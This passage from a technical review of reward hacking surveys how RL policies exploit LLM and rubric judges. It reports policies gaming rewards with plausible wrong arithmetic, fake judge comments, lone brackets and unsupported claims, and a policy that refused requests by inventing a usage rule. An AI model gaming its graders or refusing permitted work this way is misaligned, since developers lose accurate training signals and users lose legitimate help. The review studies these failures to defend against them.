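| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 | 33% → 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 34 | 0.80 | 61% → 44% |
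| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 23 | 0.65 | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |

The policy began exploiting the judge after 13 to 49 steps, having written only about 800 to 3,100 answers. No pair's average held-out accuracy gained more than four points at any evaluation, even though the judges' acceptance of the same answers rose in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded it.

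To check how much of this the judges caused, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points, so its flat accuracy under the judges came from their rewards. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero, so it might have learned nothing in 150 steps under any judge. But its accuracy did not collapse, ending at 32%, so the weakest judges' rewards caused the falls to 2% and 9%.

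This would not have been apparent from the training problems alone. The accuracy of the answers sampled in training rose early in 11 of the 12 pairs, which looks like learning. Wang checked four of the rising pairs and found that the policies were mostly giving their usual answer more consistently. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy had risen by 23 percentage points on randomly sampled answers but by only 3.5 points on its most likely answers, a gain that could be due to chance.

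The wrong answers that passed contained ordinary mistakes. One problem says that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and asks for the total. The policy correctly worked out 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The correct sum is 41, yet the 7-billion Qwen judge, the best in the study, gave the solution 0.82 out of 1. Among 220 such answers examined, the first error was an incorrect setup in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In most pairs, the wrong answers that passed were shorter than those the judge caught, so padding does not explain why they passed.

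### Judge strength and the gap between judge and policy

One view is that how quickly a policy exploits its judge depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. If so, developers could keep using a judge safely as long as they upgraded it along with the policy. Another view is that only the judge's own quality matters.

Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test whether the gap between policy and judge determines how quickly the policy fools the judge. In one, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy was paired with the 3-billion Qwen judge, and the 1.5-billion policy with the 7-billion judge. The smaller policy was further behind its judge in size and measured skill, so if the gap determined the speed, it should have taken at least as long as the larger policy to fool its judge. Instead, it reached h = 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner, and its plateau was 0.40 higher. The other comparison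 came out the same way.

Across all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between judge quality and plateau was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies fooled better judges less deeply. The correlation between the gap and the plateau was −0.30, and its interval included zero. But the difference between the two correlations had an interval from −0.95 to 0.00, so the data do not formally separate the two explanations. This is because Wang computed the gap from the judge's quality and the policy's accuracy, and with only two policies the gap is nearly the same variable as judge quality. The interval is also too narrow, because it treats the pairs as independent when many of them share a judge or a policy.

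The twelve pairs also provide little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, the case that matters most for supervising very capable models. Only the Qwen3 judge was smaller than the policy it faced, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The policy fooled it almost completely, but it had also fooled a judge of its own size almost completely, so the smaller judge could hardly have done worse.

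Judge quality doesn't fully explain the plateaus either. The 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge had almost the same quality score, but their plateaus were 0.67 and 0.85. Wang tested eight other measurements that developers could make before training. The one that best fit the first eight pairs did no better than the quality score on three new judges.

### Larger policies and judges

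In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment with much more capable models. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which saw no reference answer. It judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The policy initially solved slightly fewer, but soon solved more than the judge.

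Unlike Wang's small policies, this one learned a good deal at first. Its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on checked answers, then declined while the reward kept rising. The policy also learned cruder tricks than plausible arithmetic. It inserted comments that posed as the judge's own and declared some problems flawed. The fake judge comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

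When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it faster. This result fits both explanations of the pace, because weakening the judge also changes the gap. Two attempts to make judging easier did not help. Showing the judge two solutions side by side sped up exploitation, and requiring numbered steps led to a lower peak and a rapid decline.

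Reasoning can improve a judge without making it safe from exploitation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges on open-ended requests to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that supplied the gold labels. Judges with and without written reasoning agreed with the larger model to a similar degree. But policies trained against the judges without reasoning quickly exploited them, and the policies' gold scores fell. Policies trained against the reasoning judges earned high gold scores, but an 8-billion-parameter policy did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage rule that forbade it, and declaring the refusal appropriate. Both the reasoning judge and the gold judge rated these refusals highly, so a rising gold score isn't proof of good answers when the gold labels come from another language model.

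A bigger policy doesn't seem to protect against exploitation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same growth in wrongly credited answers with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. But frozen judges do not always fail. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter policies against a safety judge. Harmful answers that the judge confidently passed became rarer in all 11 runs that used the judge's probability as the reward.

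### Judges that see a reference answer

Giving the judge a reference answer should make judging much easier, but the policy can still fool it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, consistently rewarded these openers even though it had been given the correct answer.

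They then submitted ten such strings to a range of judges. On one set of questions from many subjects, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter one 12%. GPT-4o accepted it 29% of the time, OpenAI's o1 3% and Claude 4 less than 1%. Larger judges were often more vulnerable. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped substantially, perhaps because a judge that sees only two answers can do little except compare them.

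Knowing which wrong answers a judge accepts doesn't tell developers which ones a policy will exploit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter judge to recognize matching answers better, which improved its accuracy on a fixed test set. But after about 450 training iterations, the policy began passing with a lone "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, and its real performance collapsed. The original judge also accepted many such strings when the researchers tried them, but the policy never exploited this. The researchers suspected their policy wasn't strong enough to find the flaws.

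### Which flaw a policy finds first

Lyu and colleagues tested a more specific explanation based on exposure, which is the expected number of rewards per step that a trick earns at the start of training. If a policy writes 256 answers per step, 2.1% of them claim that advanced algorithms have confirmed the answer, and the judge accepts this claim 61% of the time, the trick earns about 3.3 rewards per step. If another trick, a bare statement that some theorem proves the answer, appears in 0.6% of answers and passes 90% of the time, it earns only about 1.4. The policy should therefore exploit the first trick sooner, even though the judge is better at catching it.

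The researchers' 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produced such tricks on its own, so they had to train it to. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with strings from the 14 families of tricks. They divided the families into three groups, and each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, depending on its group. They then prepared two more policies with these rates rotated among the groups, so that every trick appeared once at every rate. This broke any natural link between how often the policy used a trick and how often the judges accepted it.

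Before training, the researchers tried each string on 471 problems to see how often each judge accepted it. They also sampled each policy 4,000 times per set of problems to see how often it used each trick. All the judges saw the reference answer. The 36 main runs consisted of:

- 24 runs with four judges, on hard and on easy problems, from each of the three starting policies
- 9 runs with three further judges, on hard problems only
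- 3 control runs without planted tricks

A trick counted as exploited once the share of test answers that used it and passed despite being wrong had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first trick to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often spread first in only 6 of these runs, and the one that the policy used most often in only 2. No trick with an exposure below 1.92 spread in any main run. Above that level, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset, from about step 140 at an exposure of 2 to about step 70 at an exposure of 4, according to the researchers' fitted curve.

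Exposure also explains what Huang and colleagues saw. Lyu and colleagues included both of Huang's 1.5-billion-parameter judges in their study. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original judge on 13%, so a policy that sometimes wrote "{" received far more reward from the fine-tuned judge. The original judge's highest exposure passed 1.92 with only one of the three starting policies, and only that policy exploited the judge.

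A judge's static accuracy was a poor predictor of which tricks the policy would exploit. The researchers measured how often each predictor ranked an exploited trick above an unexploited one, across all tricks and runs with the first four judges. Exposure did so 97% of the time, the judge's acceptance rate for the trick 94%, and the judge's overall accuracy 38%, which is worse than chance. They had measured accuracy on the policy's ordinary responses, half of them right and half wrong. Those almost never consist of a single bracket, so a judge could score well on them and still accept a lone "{" as correct.

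Wang's finding that policies fooled better judges to a lesser degree is compatible with this, because Wang's policies exploited ordinary wrong solutions, the same kind of answer Wang had used to measure the judges' quality. Testing a judge on ordinary answers therefore seems to help predict how far policies can exploit it with ordinary mistakes, but not with tricks that look nothing like an answer.

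The 12 successes are not fully independent because they came from only three starting policies. Planted strings also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers addressed both problems in six more runs, each with its own starting policy and only two planted tricks, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the tricks so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six runs, but it predicts only the first exploit. In three of these runs, the other trick later overtook the winner, and each time it was the trick the judge accepted more often.

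The three control runs, without planted tricks, led to no exploitation, but this is not reassuring because they covered only one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, 300 steps and 14 known kinds of trick. Huang's 7-billion-parameter policy found "{" without any planting, and the Gemini policy learned to impersonate its judge. Newer judges vary in how often they accept such tricks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 85% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B, which the researchers tested but did not train against, accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 1.5% of problems.

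### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. No trick spread in runs on easy problems, which the policy had solved five to seven times in eight. In 7 of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, the run on hard problems was exploited and the run on easy problems was not.

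GRPO's way of computing rewards explains much of this. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group. Accepted answers score 1 and rejected ones 0, so the average is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1−q)/7). An accepted answer exceeds the average by 1 − q, and dividing by the standard deviation gives its advantage:

√(7(1−q)/(8q)).

When only one of the eight answers is accepted (q = 1/8), it gets √6.125, or about 2.5. That is more than four times what each accepted answer gets when six are accepted (q = 3/4), which is √0.292, or about 0.54.

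The penalty for a rejected answer, by contrast, grows with q. By the same calculation, a rejected answer's advantage is −√(7q/(8(1−q))), which is about −0.35 when q is 1/8 and −1.6 when q is 3/4. To spread, a trick has to pass more often than the policy's other answers do. For example, a trick that passes half the time averages (2.5 − 0.35)/2, or about +1.1, on the hard problem, so training makes it more common. On the easy problem it averages (0.54 − 1.6)/2, or about −0.5, so training makes it less common.

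The contrast was smaller in the real runs. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so an accepted trick had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the calculation suggests that developers should worry most about problems at the edge of a policy's ability, where the policy can also learn the most from training.

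### Patching a judge

Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one known trick outright, and the policy still exploited the judge in all four. In two runs, they blocked the trick that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had originally exploited a different trick and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the trick that had spread first, and the policy switched to another. This delayed the first exploit by only 10 and 20 steps.

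Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted 30% of answers that used the trick with the highest exposure after the block, compared with 26% of the policy's answers overall. Because this difference was so small, training barely reinforced the trick and it never spread. A measure that subtracts the average acceptance rate would have ranked the trick lower, but it would also have predicted the wrong first exploit.

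Retraining the judge on a whole class of flaws works better than blocking a single one. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges almost always rejected the ten test strings, none of which had appeared among the fragments. On the two general question sets, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the strings at most 3% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter judge up to about 5%. The smaller judge also agreed with human verdicts as well as before. These rates cover only a fixed list of strings, and a policy in training can produce others.

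How easily a policy can exploit a judge also depends on the type of judge. xVerify, a family of judges fine-tuned to compare an answer with a reference and give a verdict without written reasoning, accepted almost none of the tricks. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, no policy exploited the 0.5-billion-parameter version, even with the tricks planted. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against the 3-billion-parameter version, and the judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of those GPT-4o would have given. They think written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. But leaving out the reasoning is not enough to protect a judge, since Wang's judges also answered with a single Yes or No, though they had no reference answer and had not been trained for the task.

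When the judge had no reference answer, having it produce its own worked best. Zhou first told the 4-billion-parameter judge to recompute each solution and reject it if uncertain, but it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers that training had produced. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's solution throughout. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's solution and accepted only answers that exactly matched its own. When this version provided the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy hardly changed.

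Having the judge commit to its own answer first works only if it can solve the problem. If it answers independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its error rate. The 4-billion-parameter judge solved 93% of these grade-school problems. On harder programming tasks, Zhou let judges pick the best of 16 candidate programs and measured how far the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate. Committing first cut this excess from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

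## Language models grading against a rubric during training

Medical advice and scientific explanations rarely have one correct answer that a judge could compare with. For such tasks, developers often give each prompt a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. A language model gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it credits:

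R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_d·g_d) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_d)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge credits that criterion and 0 if not. Some rubrics also list faults, which have negative weights. In one version of the formula, an answer earns the absolute value of a fault's weight if the judge finds the fault absent, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

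Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and an answer meets the first and third. The answer should score 0.7, but it scores 1 if the judge wrongly credits the second criterion too. If the other answers in its GRPO group average 0.8, this single mistake turns a negative advantage into a positive one, and training reinforces an answer it should have discouraged.

A rubric reward is easier to inspect than a single overall score because developers can see which criteria contributed to it. But both the judge and the rubric usually stay fixed during training, and a policy can exploit flaws in either.

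### Credit that a stronger panel rejects

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and scientific questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training.

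Their exploitation rate measures how much of the policy's newest credit is undeserved. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint, then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. Because the rate covers only new credits, it can't be compared directly with Wang's fooled fraction.

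| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, training against the weak judge still raised the reward according to the panel from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, though it slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The exploitation rate probably rose partly because the policy ran out of real improvements, so most of the new credits were undeserved. Each combination of judge and domain had only one training run, so small differences between the rates mean little.

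HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provided an outside check, with GPT-4.1 grading the answers. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 diagnose each of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria across the four runs. The errors fell into three types of similar size:

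- **Partial credit for compound criteria (36%).** The criterion requires several things, and the judge accepts an answer with only some of them.
- **Treating implied content as stated (35%).** The judge infers a claim that the answer never makes, or overlooks a missing explanation.
- **Imprecise matching (29%).** The judge accepts a related concept, or an answer that is merely on the right topic.

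The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy apparently earned more and more credit from the same kinds of judging mistakes.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether judges would give credit for answers that lacked the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70%. In one case, the rubric required the policy to ask where a patient lived, and the judge gave credit for a remark that guidelines differ by region. When Fan and Yoon trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against either judge, its reward rose while its score from a stronger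 panel fell. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and reduced it by randomly leaving out criteria at each step.

### What a better judge cannot fix

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves out something important. If no criterion penalizes false statements or padding, the policy loses no reward for producing them, however capable the judge is.

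To separate this problem from judging errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained under the strong judge with the untrained model's. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

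The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways an answer can go wrong. During training, the policy's score on the first group rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims.

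The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the reversal. The researchers told the rubric-free judges to pay special attention to factual errors, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These are reasonable standards for medical advice, but they favour the untrained model's short answers. A stronger training judge roughly halved the drop in overall quality in medicine and cut it by about four-fifths in science, but the rubric-free judges still preferred the untrained model in all four runs.

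This evidence is correlational, but a later experiment changed the rubric reward itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on medical rubrics and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria specific to each question, the kind it had trained on. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. In response to "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

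The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the policy to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. This raised the second score from 26.0 to 34.2, so the omission did cause part of the damage. But they found another cause in the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important point by satisfying easier ones. Before training, they edited the model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

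They then kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the verdicts were combined. Giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9. Having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall mark raised it to 36.7. Halving the maximum answer length hardly helped, giving a score of 27.1. Even combining the overall mark with the added criterion raised the score to only 44.1, ten points below the untrained model.

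A rubric can also require a false claim, especially when a language model writes it. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write rubrics for 150 questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well. Depending on which model wrote the rubrics, 8% to 26% of these answers made unsupported claims yet scored at least as high as an honest answer. One question called for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. The rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, and the dishonest answer scored 100 against 36 for the honest one. The judge was following the rubric, so a more accurate judge would have made the same mistake. Claude Opus 5 could read the rubrics, and a policy in training might not find the same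 attacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair such defects before training begins.

### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models grade every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They found one in how the policy's answers change when the policy is given the rubric.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy found each answer, once with the rubric in view and once without it. The self-internalization gap is the average difference:

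gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative, because the answers are more probable when the policy is given the rubric that shaped them. A gap of −0.2, for example, means that removing the rubric makes each token about 82% as likely, as a geometric mean. As the gap approaches zero, the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it would write with it.

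The rubric-guided answers are a useful target because even the untrained model could follow a rubric it was shown. The panel gave its medical answers 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. The guided answers stayed good throughout training under the weak judge, so a shrinking gap meant that the ordinary answers were improving. If the policy learns phrases that only fool the training judge, the gap stops shrinking.

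The gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each of the four main runs. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak. Under the weak judge, the training judge's reward kept rising until the end or very close to it, so it didn't help show when to stop. Across medical policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the checkpoint at the gap's peak had a panel reward at most 0.13 percentage points below that of the best checkpoint. The checkpoint with the highest training reward was 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best. The gap was therefore a good guide to when to stop, but stopping at the right time made little difference in these runs because the panel's reward fell only slightly after its peak.

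Developers can't use the gap to detect omissions in the rubric, because the guided answers are written to satisfy the same rubric. The rubric-free judges rated the policies trained under the strong judge worse than the untrained model, even though the gap had kept narrowing until the end of training, suggesting steady progress.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a bias of their own:

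total reward = clean rubric score + α × b

One judge gives the clean score. A second judge checks only for a chosen feature and sets b to 1 if it finds it and 0 otherwise. The researchers set α to 0.5 in the main runs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. On each dataset, they rewarded four features separately: particular words, a warm or polite tone, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format.

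The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In the table, onset is the step at which both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among top-scoring answers had passed set thresholds. The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

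| Tasks | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

On both sets of tasks, the policy exploited a bias sooner if the favoured feature tended to appear in good answers. One explanation is that rewarding good answers also makes the feature more common, even before the bonus has much effect. But the odds ratio doesn't measure how often the feature appears, which was central to the exposure measure used by Lyu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two unexploited features, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, were too rare for the policy to find in time. Six runs are too few to separate the effect of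 a feature's frequency from the effect of its association with good answers.

Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. The exception was the format bias on VerInstruct, where the feature's frequency took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. This format was difficult for the policy to produce. When asked for it directly, the untrained model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. With a larger bonus, the policy began exploiting the biases earlier but in the same order.

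The policy found the self-praise bonus much later than two other biases, but the bonus did more harm. On HealthBench, training with the clean reward raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Training with the other two biases raised it slightly, to 43.2 and 44.4. A short training run might therefore miss the most harmful flaw.

The researchers also built an AI agent to find when the exploitation began, using training logs that showed the answers and total rewards but not the clean scores or bonuses. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed what had changed, and searched the steps in between. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which examined fixed checkpoints one at a time, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Both had an easier task than they would in ordinary training, where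 several biases can operate at once and the rewards for them may be smaller.

### Whether a panel can supply the gold labels

Most of these results use language models for both the gold labels and the training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and scientific experts on about 6,400 verdicts. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies passes and how well it identifies failures, with 100 as a perfect score. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. But GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members.

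This makes the results for the strong judge hard to interpret. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that GPT-OSS-120B newly credited, but the comparison with experts gives little reason to assume that the panel was right each time. The researchers call their exploitation rates conservative because all three members must reject a criterion, but that holds only if the members don't share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that shared errors reduced a panel of nine judges to about two independent votes. The experts also graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not trained against these judges, so the comparison didn't cover the outputs most likely to fool the panel.

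Human labels are also an imperfect standard. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used DeepSeek-V4-Pro for its main scores. On a separate set of HealthBench answers, that model's agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a similar measure, while physicians' agreement with one another averaged 0.65.

Replacing the gold judge can change a result's size or even reverse it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference and GPT-5.6-luna in 94% of its own. In science, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in only 1% of such pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. The trained model's scientific answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges weighed these qualities differently.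 Qin and colleagues kept the rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the model setup that checked for unsupported claims. The measured exploitation rate rose from 33% to 76% with one replacement and to 67% with another.

Changes during training are more informative than the rates themselves. As Yang and colleagues point out, a gold judge with a constant bias would score every checkpoint too high or too low by the same amount, so the bias can't make quality appear to fall while the training reward rises. Errors that change along with the policy's outputs could still have that effect. A falling panel score is therefore good evidence of exploitation, particularly if an independent benchmark score falls too, as HealthBench did under the weak judge. A rising panel score is weaker evidence of improvement because the panel may share the training judge's errors, as with the refusals that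 Liu and colleagues saw.

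## Using several judges, or varying what is judged

A trick that gets past one judge may not get past another. Developers can therefore score each output with several judges during training. They can also keep a single judge and change what it scores from step to step, so that no trick earns a high score every time.

### Ways of combining scores

An ensemble combines the scores of several judges into one reward. The simplest rule is to take the mean. The minimum is more cautious, because an output then scores well only if every judge rates it highly. Another cautious rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

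R = mean − λ × variance

Here the variance is that of the judges' scores for one output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose four judges give a bad answer 1 point and a fifth overrates it at 6, while all five give a good answer 1.5. The mean favours the bad answer, 2 to 1.5. The bad answer scores only 1 under the minimum, and 0 when its variance of 4, multiplied by λ = 0.5, is subtracted from its mean. The good answer scores 1.5 under both of these rules, so both favour it. But if all five judges overrate the bad answer at 6, it scores 6 under every rule. An ensemble therefore only helps if its judges make mistakes on different outputs.

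Taking the minimum also requires the judges to use a common scale. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between rewards, so one reward model may score every answer to a prompt five points lower than another. The minimum would then always come from that model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a term to reward model training that pulls the sum of the rewards for each pair of answers toward zero.

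Running five judges takes about five times as much compute as running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less compute, such as several small output layers on one shared network, or several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The adapters gave more protection against reward hacking than the output layers. Developers can also average the parameters of several reward models into a single model. This generally works only if the models started from the same pretrained network, which limits how different their errors can be. An ensemble can also combine successive versions of one reward model, or a text classifier and a probe that reads a model's internal activity.

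### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what happens when each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent and there are k judges, then

- variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k
- expected disagreement = Var(u) × (k − 1)/k

Adding judges shrinks the Var(u)/k term but does not change Var(c). Disagreement depends only on u, so close agreement can mean that the judges are all correct or that they are all wrong in the same way.

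The judges' scores alone can't be used to tell whether the judges share an error. If every judge gives an answer 5 points, the answer may deserve 5, or it may deserve 2 and every judge has overrated it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that this ambiguity holds in general, so finding shared errors requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

A stronger judge is an imperfect source of such evidence. Whenever it rates an answer too low, every judge in the ensemble appears to have rated it too high, which looks like a shared error. Two outside standards can solve this if their errors are unrelated, because an error in one won't recur in the other. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing standards that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge.

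### Early results with reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

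With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. Quality never declined when the ensemble took the minimum of its models' scores or penalized disagreement among them, but it did decline when the ensemble took the plain mean and the labels were noisy.

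In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Preventing it with a single reward model required a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the policy's quality.

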